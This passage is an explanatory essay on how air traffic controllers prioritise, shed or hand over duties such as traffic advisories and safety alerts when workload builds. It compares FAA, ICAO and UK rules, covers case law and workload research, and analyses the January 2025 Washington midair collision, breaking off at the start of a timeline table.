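The controller must make "all reasonable endeavours" to provide what the pilot asks for. When workload prevents this, the Civil Aviation Authority allows the controller either to agree to a Traffic Service but pass less traffic information, or to provide a different service, which for this pilot would be a Basic Service. A controller who reduces traffic information must tell the pilot, give the reason and say how long the reduction will probably last. The authority uses "shall" for this requirement and defines the word as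 mandatory, but it concedes that controllers may not always manage to give the warning in time.

The notice is useful because pilots can't reliably judge a controller's workload from the radio. The authority points out that a controller may be very busy even when the radio is quiet and few aircraft are about. The controller might be on the telephone to another unit, for example. A pilot who assumes that a quiet frequency means there are few aircraft nearby will look out of the window less.

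A pilot who accepts a Basic Service should no longer expect reports about particular aircraft. The controller should still mention known activity in general terms, such as heavy gliding over a town, in so far as practical. The Civil Aviation Authority says in a leaflet for pilots that even this is subject to workload. However, a controller who considers that a definite risk of collision exists must warn the pilot, and the paragraph setting out this duty contains no exception for workload. The authority derives the duty from the European rules of the air, which Britain kept in its own law after leaving the EU. As with the FAA's safety alert, the duty starts only when the controller has noticed the danger, and a Basic Service doesn't require the controller to look for it.

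The Civil Aviation Authority also tells controllers not to add parts of one service to another, even to be helpful. Pilots who regularly get traffic reports under a Basic Service will come to expect them and may ask for the wrong service next time. The danger is greatest on a busy day, when a controller may stop giving the extra reports. This doesn't reduce the agreed service, so the controller has nothing to announce, but the pilot loses reports he was relying on.

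These arrangements may change. In early 2026 the Civil Aviation Authority asked controllers and service providers for their views on modernising the rules (*Call for Information on Future Air Traffic Services Rulemaking*, 2026). According to IFISA's *UK Airspace Modernisation Strategy (AMS)*, Britain intends to align its flight information services with ICAO's principles.

### Ranking services and ranking tasks

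Only ICAO's Annex 11 ranks one whole service above another. The FAA ranks tasks, with two fixed at the top. ICAO's Doc 4444 varies the strength of its wording from task to task but gives no overall order. Britain grades the services that pilots can choose and lets the controller move a pilot to a lower one, but collision warnings are compulsory even in the lowest.

Controllers can apply a ranking of services quickly, because they only need to know which service a message belongs to. But the ranking is crude, since one service can contain both trivial and urgent messages. Under 4.1.2, a report about a closing aircraft has the same rank as a forecast for an airport two hours away. Such a rule needs an exception for urgent messages. Britain wrote one into its Basic Service, and the FAA gets the same result by ranking safety alerts separately. ICAO's precedence rule has only its note about aircraft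 near the ground, which wouldn't cover the small aircraft in the cruise.

Ranking tasks handles urgency better but makes it hard to tell the pilot what is missing. A service has a name and the pilot knows whether it is running, so a controller can announce a reduction once, in a few seconds, and it holds until further notice. But telling a pilot "I am not going to report the aircraft at your two o'clock" takes as long as reporting it. That may be part of why the FAA, which lets controllers drop advisories one at a time, doesn't require them to say that they have stopped, while Britain does.

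Even the British notice takes up time on the frequency, which is hardest to spare when the controller is already behind. The controller would do best to give it early, before the sector gets busy. But in Class G, pilots may appear without warning and manoeuvre without asking, and the Civil Aviation Authority says nobody can predict a controller's workload there.

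## Who decides that workload no longer permits a service?

In the United States, the controller who is falling behind usually decides whether workload still permits a service, alone, on the spot and without a numerical threshold. A supervisor can change how much work reaches the controller, and a facility's manager can decide months ahead which services to offer at which airports. But only the controller can decide whether there is time to tell a pilot about a nearby light aircraft.

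That is hard to judge well during a rush. To know that there is no time for an advisory, a controller has to know what else will soon need attention, and a controller who has fallen behind has spent less time looking. Under the FAA's order *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2024), controllers should therefore use present and forecast traffic to predict an overload, then act to prevent or lessen it.

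### Asking for help before the sector fills

Paragraph 2-1-26 of the FAA's main order requires controllers to make sure the supervisor knows about conditions that affect their sector, including weather, equipment status, emergencies and "potential sector overload." Controllers should therefore speak up before they are overloaded, and the paragraph has no exception for those who are too busy to call. The supervisor may be a manager or a fellow controller the facility has put in charge of the shift.

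The supervisor's powers come from Order JO 7210.3, the FAA's rulebook for running facilities. According to *Chapter 2. Administration of Facilities*, supervisors manage the volume and flow of traffic and assign people to positions. A supervisor who hears of a coming overload can add an associate to help the radar controller, split the aircraft between two controllers, or arrange for neighbouring facilities to send traffic more slowly. The controller can also refuse radar service to visual flights.

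These measures limit the load on one person. Load shedding happens after the work has arrived, when the controller drops or delays part of it. A pilot who is held on the ground or refused knows they are losing time, but a pilot whose traffic advisories stop may not know they have lost some protection. Limiting the load is safer, but someone has to see the overload coming. Before a second controller can take over half a sector, the first has to brief them on the traffic, the weather and any unresolved questions. If the supervisor waits until the peak, splitting the sector adds to the first controller's work before reducing it.

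A few of the limits have firm triggers. Some towers let an aircraft line up on the runway and wait there for its takeoff clearance. While a tower does this, the FAA forbids it to combine the local controller's job with ground control or any other non-local job. At other times a tower may combine them only when traffic is "significantly reduced", which the FAA doesn't define. The FAA's *Chapter 10. Terminal Operations, Services, and Equipment* gives a numerical trigger for airports with gate-hold procedures, where towers start them when departure delays exceed 15 minutes or are likely to. Crews then call before starting their engines and get a time to start or taxi. The 15-minute threshold measures delay, not workload, but holding aircraft at the gate also leaves fewer of them on the taxiways for the ground controller to watch.

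The supervisor isn't always free to notice an overload. The FAA requires supervisors to listen to the radio and telephone lines only "workload permitting", so the person best placed to see that a controller is struggling may also be too busy to listen. Supervisors may also have to work a position themselves, though the FAA says they should do so only to a limited extent, such as when activity is low. A controller who works a watch alone also takes on the supervisor's duties, and has nobody else in the room to tell about an overload.

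The FAA has been trying to free supervisors from other work. In its notice *Watch Supervision Assignments*, it argued that making supervision a separate job would make supervisors more present and effective. The FAA (2026) amended the paragraph on supervisors' assignments in January. Facilities must now fill the separate job "to the maximum extent possible" and report to a district manager every period when they can't. These reports show the FAA when supervisors were doing two jobs, but not what controllers dropped during those periods.

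### Decisions made before the shift

For some services, a manager decides in advance. Pilots flying under visual rules often practise instrument approaches in clear weather so that they can fly them safely in cloud. At some airports, the FAA has controllers separate these pilots from other traffic, which adds to the controllers' workload.

The FAA requires this separation at an approach facility's primary airport, normally the one where the facility is based. For other airports with basic radar service, the manager must decide where to offer it after weighing the effect on operations. The manager lists the chosen airports in a facility directive and publishes the list in a Letter to Airmen, a notice to pilots that also gives the radio frequencies. Pilots can find the letter through the airport's notices, according to *IFR Fix*, an article from AOPA, the American association of private pilots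 and aircraft owners. The article gives examples from Rochester, New York, and Bangor, Maine.

At an airport where the facility doesn't offer separation, the controller must tell the pilot so, using wording in the FAA's *Practice Approaches* that ends with "no separation services provided". The controller must also give the pilot traffic information or say whom to contact for it. The pilot can learn before takeoff that the service is missing and hears it again on the radio.

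Facilities can still withdraw the service on a given day. In 2015 someone asked the FAA what its order meant by offering practice approaches "to the extent possible". The FAA (2015) replied that when traffic volume or workload prevented a controller from providing separation, pilots had to be told of the delay, and that staff could not withhold the service indefinitely.

The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2025) cancelled that interpretation in August 2025. Facilities may now suspend practice approaches under a "temporary condition", such as a staff shortage, an equipment problem or a VIP movement. The word "temporary" implies that the service will return, but the FAA no longer says explicitly that a facility can't withhold it indefinitely. The new examples don't include traffic volume or workload, though other conditions may also qualify.

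A manager can plan for practice approaches because they happen at known airports and pilots ask for them. The manager also has time to check radar and radio coverage and consider staffing. Traffic advisories are hard to plan for in the same way because nobody can list in advance which two aircraft will converge on a given day.

### How examiners score an omission

Instructors and supervisors assess controllers with FAA Form 3120-25, which has 28 items. "Provides additional services" is one of them, and "understands priority of duties" is another. In simulated evaluations, the trainee starts with 100 points and loses some for each error. The FAA weights the errors much as it ranks the duties:

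| Error | Category on the form | Points lost each time | Most the category can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed safety alert | Separation | 16 | No limit |
| Hazardous weather not passed on | Weather | 8 | No limit |
| Duties done in the wrong order | Control judgment | 5 | 20 |
| Additional service left out | Methods and procedures | 5 | 20 |

A trainee whose only errors are twenty omitted bird reports still scores 80, because trainees lose no further points for omissions after the fourth. A trainee whose only errors are two missed safety alerts scores 68. Before the FAA adopted this scale, its *Air Traffic Technical Training* (2018) distinguished more sharply between types of error, allowing no separation errors in a simulated scenario but up to five errors in methods and procedures on the radar simulator.

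The FAA lists traffic advisories on the scale under both additional services and the separation item on resolving conflicts between instrument and visual flights. Examiners may deduct points in only one category for each error, so they can deduct either 5 points or 16 for the same missing advisory, depending on the category they choose. That choice probably depends on how close the two aircraft came.

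During real traffic, a supervisor instead rates each item as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. To certify a trainee, the supervisor must find every applicable item satisfactory and use questions or simulation to check any that didn't come up. The form has boxes for light, moderate or heavy traffic and four levels of complexity, but the FAA doesn't say how many omissions heavy traffic excuses, so the supervisor has to judge whether there was time for the advisory. This judgment should be better than the controller's, because the supervisor has been watching without having to talk to anyone.

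The FAA's safety oversight service, which monitors the part of the agency that runs air traffic control, uses a shorter version of the form. According to the FAA's *ATCT/ARTCC OJT Instruction/Evaluation Report* (2021), its examiners complete six of the items and must base their criticisms on the safety standards in Order 7110.65. Facilities keep recordings of these sessions for 24 months.

Both kinds of evaluation cover a small sample of a controller's work, and controllers presumably take more care when an examiner is sitting beside them. On an ordinary shift, an advisory that a controller did not give is hard to find afterwards. A facility's reviewers would have to replay the radar and the radio together, pick out the aircraft that passed close to each other without an advisory, and work out how busy the controller was. They have little reason to do so unless a pilot complains or something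 goes wrong.

### What judges ask afterwards

After an accident, a judge may review a controller's decision about workload, because victims and their families can sue the United States for a controller's negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act. These cases are heard without a jury. The act exempts "discretionary functions", which are choices that involve judgment about social, economic or political policy, but the exemption does not cover a controller's discretion over additional services. vLex's legal handbook *Section 10.52 Air Traffic Controller Liability* (2016) explains that controllers' acts and omissions fall outside the exemption, and cites a 1955 appeals court decision.

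The law firm Fox Rothschild points out that high-level decisions about staffing and other resources may still be exempt. A court could therefore examine whether a controller had time for an advisory but decline to examine whether the FAA should have provided a second controller. It would then scrutinize the overloaded controller's choice more closely than the staffing decision that caused the overload.

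Victims do sue over services near the bottom of the ranking. *Remo v. United States Federal Aviation Administration* (Van Antwerpen, 1994) arose from a collision between two small aircraft in Pennsylvania that killed seven people. The plaintiffs complained that a radar controller had not told the pilot he was handling about the other aircraft. A late advisory can also do harm without a collision. In *Lakomy v. United States*, as summarised by Quimbee, a jet's collision avoidance system issued an instruction to descend, and the pilots manoeuvred so abruptly that several flight attendants were seriously hurt. Seconds later, a controller told the pilots that a Cessna was nearby but no threat. The attendants sued because the controllers had not mentioned it sooner, and the government denied negligence.

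Kreindler, a law firm known for representing accident victims, writes in an article for lawyers that a controller who becomes aware of a potential collision risk owes a duty to visual flights if workload "permits an alert or advisory". This is right for advisories but understates the government's duty on alerts, which a controller who is aware of the danger must issue however busy the sector is.

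A court can also find a controller negligent for failing to notice a danger. The Southern District of Indiana's *In Re Greenwood Air Crash* (1995) concerned a collision that killed six people about two miles from Greenwood Airport in September 1992. The controller knew that one pilot intended to land at Greenwood. Less than 45 seconds later, another pilot told him by radio that he was taking off from there. Both aircraft were on the radar display and on a potential collision course. The court found that the controller was not paying enough attention to the display, that his failure to become aware of the danger was negligent, and that he breached his primary duty to prevent collisions by not warning the pilot.

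So a controller can't rely on the word "aware" in the safety alert rule when the information was in front of him. A heavy workload would be a better defence, since the FAA accepts that workload affects what a controller could reasonably have recognised. But the government would need evidence of what the controller was doing in those 45 seconds.

Plaintiffs must also show that the controller's negligence caused the accident. Many claims fail on this point, so the judge never has to decide how busy the controller was. In *Anders v. United States of America*, a pilot flying under visual rules had asked for "flight following", a radar service that controllers provide if workload permits. He and two others died in a crash. After a trial, the judge rejected the claims because the evidence didn't show that controllers' negligence had caused the deaths. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court,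 upheld a similar result in 2009 in *Wojciechowicz v. United States*. The plaintiffs argued that the FAA's order obliged the controller to keep a Cessna clear of obstructions. The trial judge had found that the controller breached no duty, that any breach would not have caused the crash, and that the pilot's own negligence was the only cause.

### The government's admission in the Washington case

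On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle jet and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In its December 2025 answer to the victims' main complaint, the United States (2025) admitted that it had breached a duty of care and was liable, together with others, for damages. The families had filed about two dozen lawsuits by then, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Admits Liability in Chopper-Jet Crash Over Potomac River* (2025).

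On air traffic control, the government conceded only that the tower controller, who was working combined positions, did not comply with one sub-paragraph of the rules on visual separation. It also admitted that the pilots of both aircraft failed to keep a lookout that would have let them see and avoid each other. The plaintiffs had claimed more broadly that controllers failed in their two most important duties, separation and safety alerts, did not give traffic advisories to both aircraft, and did not resolve a conflict alert. The government denied the rest of these claims. It has therefore admitted a fault in separation, which has first priority, but has not conceded that any alert or advisory was missing.

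It is also unclear how much the controller's error contributed to the government's liability. The United States listed the error in its answer, but the same sentence attributes liability to the Army pilots' failure to see and avoid the jet. AP's *U.S. government admits negligence in DC midair collision that killed 67 people* (2025) reported that the government was liable partly because of the controller's violation. The government also denied that the court has jurisdiction over all the negligence claims. It didn't give a reason there, but a common one is the exemption for discretionary functions, which could cover decisions about staffing the tower.

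### Discretion or a fixed trigger

The best argument for discretion is speed. A controller can drop a bird report in less time than it takes to look up whether the rules allow it. Situations also vary too much for a simple count of aircraft to set the limit. Ten airliners in a line on a clear day may be easy to handle, while five aircraft steering around a thunderstorm may not be. The FAA's form therefore has separate boxes for traffic and complexity. If the limit were too low, pilots would lose advisories that the controller had time to give, and if it were too high, a controller swamped by five aircraft in a storm might keep providing services that should have been dropped.

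The main argument against discretion is that controllers have to judge their own workload while overloaded, and hardly anyone checks that judgment. The controller in the Greenwood case had the information he needed and didn't act on it. Controllers who miss a danger because they are busy are also likely to miss the signs that they are too busy.

The FAA's triggers work because they depend on what anyone in the room can see, such as an aircraft waiting on the runway or a delay of more than 15 minutes. They suit decisions to limit the load, because a supervisor can apply them before the controller is in trouble. They would work badly for decisions about individual messages, whose value depends on where the aircraft are at that moment, so it seems sensible to leave those decisions to the controller.

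A clear trigger can become a matter of judgment when it is written into a rule. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that controllers stop doing administrative tasks, such as counting traffic, while they are moving aircraft. According to the FAA's *Document Change Proposal/Briefing Sheet* (2011), the agency agreed and changed its paragraph on supervision, which now forbids administrative duties done "to the detriment of any operational duty". Controllers can easily tell whether they are moving aircraft, but a busy controller may not realise that counting traffic is doing harm.

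The FAA could also leave the decision to the controller but require a report, as it already does for one kind of refusal. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft normally need special approval to fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically. Controllers admit some aircraft that lack this approval, such as air ambulances, if workload or traffic permits, and must tell the supervisor whenever they turn one away. A similar report when a controller stops giving traffic advisories would take a few seconds and no radio time, and it would warn the supervisor that the sector needs help.

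## What do controllers drop, delay or hand over when traffic builds?

A controller working one frequency has sixty seconds each minute for talking and listening. In an invented example, a controller has to handle three separation exchanges in one busy minute, each taking 10 seconds including the pilot's readback, and give two traffic advisories of 12 seconds each. These take 54 seconds. If a captain then asks for a shorter route, hearing and answering the request would take another 10 seconds and bring the total to 64.

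The FAA's duty priority protects only the 30 seconds of separation, so the controller has to decide about the rest. Under the tie-breaker in the FAA's note, the advisories come before the shortcut, which does nothing for safety. The captain has already used about 4 seconds asking for the shortcut, and if the controller spends 1 more on "stand by", the total for the minute is 59 seconds. If another pair of aircraft then starts to converge, a fourth separation exchange raises the total to 69 seconds. The controller has to drop one advisory, which brings it down to 57.

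If a controller doesn't mention a nearby aircraft to a pilot and the two pilots don't see each other, the controller may have to issue a safety alert a minute later, suggest a turn, and perhaps call the other aircraft as well. Suppose this takes 20 seconds. The alert has first priority, so it can't wait, and the controller may be just as busy then.

Even so, dropping advisories saves airtime overall. Each dropped advisory saves 12 seconds, so the controller would lose airtime only if more than three in five ended in a 20-second alert, and the real share must be far smaller. Pilots, however, lose time to react. Because dropping an advisory usually does little harm, a controller who does it on busy days will rarely learn from experience that it was a bad idea.

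Real frequencies can be about as full as the invented one. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix analysed radio traffic at five TRACONs and found that each aircraft used about 13 messages and 76 seconds of airtime. That is nearly 6 seconds a message, or about 12 for a message and its reply. In the approach sectors, a new aircraft called every 86 seconds on average. If each used 76 seconds, the frequency would be busy for 53 seconds of every minute. This figure is rough because the 76 seconds is an average over arrivals and departures.

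Radio time also leaves out the time controllers spend looking, planning and talking to colleagues. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the Washington tower controller was talking or listening to aircraft for 49% of the last 18 minutes before the January 2025 collision and 60% of the last two minutes.

### Five ways to do less

A controller who has no time for a task can omit it, postpone it, shorten it, refuse it or hand it to the pilot.

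| Response | Example | What the pilot knows | What happens to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting | The controller doesn't mention a nearby aircraft | Nothing | It disappears, unless the aircraft get close enough for an alert |
| Postponing | "Stand by" to a route request | An answer is due | It comes back, and the controller has to remember it |
| Shortening | An advisory without the other aircraft's type or direction | Part of the message | The pilot has to search with less to go on |
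| Refusing | "Unable" | The answer is no | It ends, though the pilot may ask again |
| Handing over | A pilot who sees the other aircraft agrees to avoid it | Avoiding it is now the pilot's job | The pilot does it |

A controller can refuse or postpone a request, but pilots don't ask for most traffic advisories, so a controller who has no time for one usually just doesn't give it. Postponing an advisory for two minutes has the same effect as not giving it, because the aircraft have usually passed each other by then.

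Shortening a transmission saves only a few seconds, but a controller can do it on every one. FAA inspectors sent to the Washington tower in February 2020 reported "pervasive shortcutting of standard phraseology". A shortened message can take longer overall than a full one if the pilot has to ask for it again.

### Why pilot-applied visual separation is different

When a pilot agrees to keep clear of another aircraft by sight, the controller has less to do because the pilot takes over the work of keeping the two apart. That work keeps its first priority. This differs from load shedding in the usual sense, such as dropping a bird report, where nobody does the work.

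Under the FAA's procedure for visual separation, the controller tells the pilot the other aircraft's position, direction and type, and its intentions unless they are obvious. The pilot reports it in sight. The controller then instructs the pilot to maintain visual separation, or approves it if the pilot has offered. If the aircraft are on converging courses, the controller also tells the other crew. The controller must warn the pilots if their radar marks look likely to merge. Another approved form of separation has to exist before and after visual separation is used.

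A busy controller may otherwise leave out the traffic advisory, but it is compulsory here because a pilot can't avoid an aircraft he hasn't identified. A controller who skips it leaves separation incomplete.

Visual separation takes several transmissions at the start but saves work later. Without it, controllers at the Washington airport had to keep a helicopter on a visual flight 1.5 miles or 500 feet away from an airline jet. The FAA sets no minimum distance under visual separation, so the controller no longer has to maintain one. A former operations manager told the NTSB that the tower relied on pilot-applied visual separation "99% of the time" because of where the helicopter routes ran. That is one person's estimate, but other controllers also described the practice as routine.

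In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, Wilson (2026) said that pilot-applied visual separation reduced controllers' workload and gave them a motive to authorise it as early as possible. It had worked so often that controllers expected it to work, which makes it harder to notice when a pilot isn't maintaining separation, especially under a high workload.

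Pilots had their own reasons to accept visual separation quickly. An Army instructor told investigators that he had sometimes asked for it before he could see the traffic, because he knew where the traffic was and that it was no threat, expected to see it 15 to 20 seconds later, and might have had to hold if he hadn't asked. He said he had never taught this but assumed that other pilots did it. A controller in the tower cannot check which aircraft a pilot is looking at, or whether he is looking at one at all.

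### What inspectors found at the Washington tower

The most direct evidence that controllers leave out traffic information comes from FAA compliance visits to this tower, described in the NTSB's report. Teams from outside the facility make these visits when data suggest a risk, not on a regular schedule. They may use a checklist and watch the operation.

In June 2023, a team saw many cases in which helicopters flew close to arriving aeroplanes and the controller gave neither crew traffic information. In other cases, controllers did not tell aeroplane crews about helicopters near the final approach path. None of these cases required a safety alert.

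This is roughly how busy controllers would behave under the FAA's ranking, dropping advisories first and keeping the alerts. But controllers who had got out of the habit of giving advisories, even in light traffic, would show the same pattern. The NTSB doesn't put a number on "many", and it doesn't report how often controllers did pass on the information or how heavy the traffic was, so its account can't establish whether workload would have excused the omissions. The FAA also picked the tower because something looked wrong, so omissions may be more common there than elsewhere.

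Some of the omissions may have been more serious than a missed additional service. Pilot-applied and tower-applied visual separation both include a traffic advisory, so if the controllers were relying on either one when they told neither crew about the other aircraft, they weren't applying it properly. The NTSB didn't state in its summary which form of separation was in use.

A year earlier, a visit had gone so badly that the team stopped it. A retired FAA specialist who took part testified that by the second day the team had found 33 non-compliant items, more than he had ever seen, including nonstandard phraseology and faults in how controllers applied visual separation. The team and the tower's managers turned the visit into a self-evaluation to help the facility get back into compliance.

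In November 2024, another team saw "a few occurrences" of a different shortcut. The controller told crews on final approach that nearby helicopters had them in sight and were maintaining visual separation, before the helicopter pilots had reported seeing them. The controller seems to have assumed the pilots would report this, to save time. If the helicopter pilots never saw the aeroplane, I think this would be worse than saying nothing, because it gives the aeroplane's crew a reason to stop looking for the helicopter.

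### What controllers say they do

In their own accounts, controllers emphasize slowing traffic down and talking efficiently more than leaving things out. For *Complexity in Airport Traffic Control Towers* (2006), Koros, Della Rocco and colleagues interviewed 62 controllers at six towers with heavy traffic, a mix of aircraft types or converging runways. They showed the controllers a list of 22 strategies, developed with experts' help, and asked which ones they used for particular difficulties. Most controllers used two or three at a time. Controllers cited following standard procedures in 177 of 285 discussions.

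Controllers said that in heavy traffic they also shorten their messages and let their voices show that they are busy. On a congested frequency, they take the highest-priority calls first, firmly control who speaks when, and open extra frequencies or positions. Many also mentioned slowing the operation, but some said congestion had already slowed it.

The list had no entry for leaving out a service, and omissions don't appear among the most common strategies that controllers added themselves. Controllers may still omit services without reporting it. They have little reason to volunteer omissions to researchers who work for their employer, and a controller who never noticed an aircraft can't report leaving out the advisory. The study is good evidence of which ways of coping controllers consider respectable.

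An older theory explains why the change can be gradual. Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, argued that controllers have several ways to do the same task, some of which take less effort. As demand rises, they use the easier ways more often and relax the quality standards they set for themselves, which delays overload. A change of method can therefore be an indirect sign of load, so a supervisor who hears advisories getting shorter might act before the controller asks for help.

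Nobody seems to have published how many of the advisories due at each traffic level controllers actually give. This is hard to measure partly because the FAA makes most advisories depend on the controller's judgment, so researchers would first have to settle which ones were due. A simulation could avoid this by scripting the same close encounters into light, medium and heavy traffic and counting how many the controller mentions. *The development and evaluation of a behaviorally based rating form* (Sollenberger, Stein and Gromelski, 1997) gave FAA researchers 24 scales for judging controllers' observable actions, but a rating of how well someone worked doesn't show how much they left out.

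### Do overloaded people drop the least important task first?

Experiments with pilots suggest that they mostly do. *Workload Transition*, a book on how teams cope with sudden rises in workload, describes two such experiments in its chapter *Strategic Task Management*.

Segal and Wickens (1990) had licensed pilots fly a simulated helicopter at low level. Their main task was to hold altitude and navigate accurately, but they also had to solve spatial problems and, when time allowed, make keyboard entries. When the workload rose, the pilots maintained their flying performance, solved the spatial problems less accurately, and made fewer keyboard entries or none. Raby, Wickens and Marsh (1989) had pilots fly simulated instrument approaches at three levels of workload, with extra tasks that independent observers had ranked by importance. The pilots again gave less time to the lowest-ranked tasks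 as the workload increased.

But in both studies, pilots dropped the low-priority tasks or did them badly when they could have moved them to a quieter period. In the helicopter study, they also tended to put off the extra tasks at the start of the flight, when they had time to do them. Failing to reschedule hardly matters for a traffic advisory, which expires anyway, but it matters more for a weather report or a route request that the controller could handle before or after the rush. Pilots who got a reliable forecast of changes in workload performed better, which supports the FAA's advice to predict an overload instead of reacting to it.

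In the instrument approaches, however, the pilots spent more time on the high-priority extra tasks as pressure increased, and their flying got worse. Flying accurately is continuous work that is never due at a particular moment, so it can slip gradually. Scanning the radar display is similar, since nothing prompts a controller to do it.

The chapter also cites an experiment by Wickens and Liu in which a less important task that people heard could interrupt a more important one they were watching. Similarly, a pilot's call with a route request could interrupt a controller who is studying two converging aircraft.

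Later work suggests that priority has even less influence. *Discrete task switching in overload* (Wickens, Gutzwiller and Santamaria, 2015) combined 31 experiments into a model of how people choose the next task when they can't do two at once. People favor staying with their current task over switching by about 60 to 40. When they do switch, they prefer an easier task to a harder one about 63% of the time. They are also drawn to tasks that are interesting, salient (attention-grabbing) or important, but only three studies had tested the effect of importance, and Wickens and colleagues suspected that its weight was fairly low when several tasks compete. In the instrument-approach simulations, importance affected how long pilots stayed with a task more than whether they turned to it. In another set of experiments with four tasks, people favored an easy, salient task over one they rated as more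 important and more interesting.

In the invented minute, the model predicts that the controller is more likely to deal with the captain's request than the advisory. The request arrives as a voice in the controller's headset, and approving it may take one word. The advisory makes no sound, and the controller has to find the aircraft before giving it. If controllers behaved like the people in these experiments, they would often approve the shortcut and miss the advisory, the reverse of what the FAA's tie-breaker calls for.

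How far this applies to controllers is uncertain. Most of the data concern choices made within about a second, and many of the studies didn't truly overload anyone. Controllers also train for years on a priority ranking that most participants didn't have. The pilots in the older studies, who knew which tasks mattered, did much better than the model would predict. I expect controllers to resemble those pilots when choosing between two tasks they know about, and to do worse when one of the tasks involves a danger they haven't yet noticed.

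### Services withdrawn for lack of staff

In November 2025, the FAA put in writing which services a short-staffed facility could stop providing. Congress had not passed a budget, and controllers had been working without pay since early October. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) told airlines to cut their domestic flights at 40 busy airports, starting with 4% on 7 November and reaching 10% a week later. It also let facilities without "adequate staffing levels" choose not to provide:

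- radar traffic information
- radar assistance to visual flights
- terminal radar services for visual flights
- visual flights in the traffic pattern, the circuit around an airport that pilots use to practise landings
- practice approaches for visual flights
- flights that check repaired navigation equipment
- services to parachute operations
- services to certain special or unusual operations

The list of cuts does not include safety alerts or the separation of instrument flights. Most of the cuts affect visual flights, and the first item covers traffic advisories. NBAA (2025), the business aviation association, warned its members that facilities might deny flight following.

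The list differs from ordinary load shedding in two ways. Its trigger is the facility's staffing rather than one controller's workload at that moment, although the FAA didn't say what level of staffing is adequate. Pilots could also read the list before they took off. A pilot who knows radar traffic information may be missing can choose a quieter route or a clearer day, or bring someone along to help watch for other aircraft.

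The order lasted ten days. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025) ended it at 6 a.m. on 17 November and restored normal air traffic services, after the number of facilities reporting staff shortages had steadily declined. It is hard to establish how often facilities used the list. The FAA required airlines to submit their cancelled flights every day, but the order didn't require facilities to report which services they had withheld, or from whom.

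The controller shortage continued after the shutdown. John (2026), in *Why $148,000 pay can’t fix the air traffic controller shortage*, cites a Government Accountability Office finding that the United States has about 6% fewer controllers than a decade ago and 10% more flights using the system. That is about 17% more flights per controller, though the increase probably varies by facility.

In 2026 the FAA has responded mainly by limiting traffic. According to *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026), the agency will hold Newark to 36 arrivals and 36 departures an hour through October 2027. The facility that handles Newark's approaches has 74 certified controllers against a target of 114. Airlines may also cut flights at Kennedy, LaGuardia and Washington without losing their claim to those slots in later seasons. The New York TRACON has 57% of its target number of certified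 controllers, and the FAA doesn't expect it to reach 70% until after 2027.

These limits reduce the number of airliners that controllers have to separate, which should leave more time for everything else. But they apply to airline schedules, so they don't limit how many private pilots call for flight following on a summer weekend.

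## What was left undone before the Washington collision of January 2025?

An Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Eagle jet collided over the Potomac River on the evening of 29 January 2025, half a mile southeast of Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report includes a combined transcript of the tower's radio channels and both cockpits, timed to a tenth of a second. The transcript shows what the tower controller did in the last two minutes, in what order, and which duties he never reached.

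### How the airliner came to cross the helicopter route

The airliner was arriving from Wichita with 64 people aboard and heading for runway 1, the airport's main runway. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to land instead on runway 33, which is shorter and crosses runway 1, because he had jets waiting to take off and needed a gap between arrivals. The tower had asked the approach facility to space arrivals at least four miles apart, but 9 of the last 16 had come in closer than that. The crew of the jet ahead had just turned down the same request. The airliner's captain was reluctant too, but agreed.

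With the change, the airliner would turn off the straight approach, circle, and come in from the southeast, over Helicopter Route 4. Helicopters used this route to pass the airport along the river at no more than 200 feet, and the Black Hawk was about to fly down it for its pilot's annual evaluation. The controller cleared the airliner to land on runway 33 and did not speak to its crew again before the collision 4 minutes and 20 seconds later.

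### Two positions, one controller

The tower had a separate helicopter position with its own frequency. That night one controller worked both that position and local control, so he handled arrivals, departures and helicopters on two frequencies. Pilots on both frequencies could hear him, but the airliner's crew and the helicopter's crew could not hear each other.

Under the tower's procedures, the helicopter position "should normally be de-combined" on weekdays between 10 a.m. and 9:30 p.m. Soper (2026), who led the investigation's air traffic control group, showed the NTSB's board that this wording had weakened from "must be open" in 2016 to "must normally be decombined" in 2023 and "should normally be decombined" in 2024. In June 2023 the tower also stopped requiring supervisors to log when they combined the positions, and in June 2024 it stopped requiring them to log why. On the day of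 the collision, an earlier supervisor had combined the positions at 3:40 p.m., and investigators could not establish the reason.

The supervisor on duty told investigators he had enough staff that evening to open the helicopter position but didn't think the traffic called for it. Three certified controllers were on a break. Asked to rate the traffic's complexity from 1 to 5, the controller gave it a 3 or 4, the controller's assistant a 4 and the supervisor a 2. The supervisor remembered the tower handling "one helicopter at a time", although the controller had between three and five on frequency each time the NTSB counted them in the last 20 minutes before the collision.

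The supervisor had been at his position for almost two and a half hours. The FAA's agreement with the controllers' union says controllers should not have to work more than two hours without a break, but it does not cover supervisors. The NTSB concluded that he was probably less alert than he should have been, partly because of his long time on position and partly because of complacency. It cited an experiment in a simulated radar room in which people took longer to detect complex conflicts after 90 minutes on task.

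The controller felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, with ten aircraft on frequency. He considered asking the supervisor to split the positions, but a helicopter left the airspace and he didn't ask. He later said two more helicopters would have made him ask. Two more called in the last 100 seconds, when he no longer had time to brief a second controller. The FAA requires controllers to report a potential overload, but the NTSB found nothing in the tower's procedures or training documents about when to ask for relief.

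By 90 seconds before the collision, the controller was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. His radio calls had risen from about 4.5 a minute to 7.7 a minute in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate, and that combining them increased his workload and harmed his performance. But it found only that a second controller "might" have given the helicopter a better and earlier advisory. Some controllers at the tower preferred combined positions in light traffic because one person could follow every aircraft without coordinating with a colleague.

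### The last two minutes

The table follows the controller's work from his first message about the airliner to the collision.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the Army helicopter about the airliner, 6.5 nautical miles away. The helicopter's instructor pilot reports it in sight, and the controller approves visual separation | Separation |
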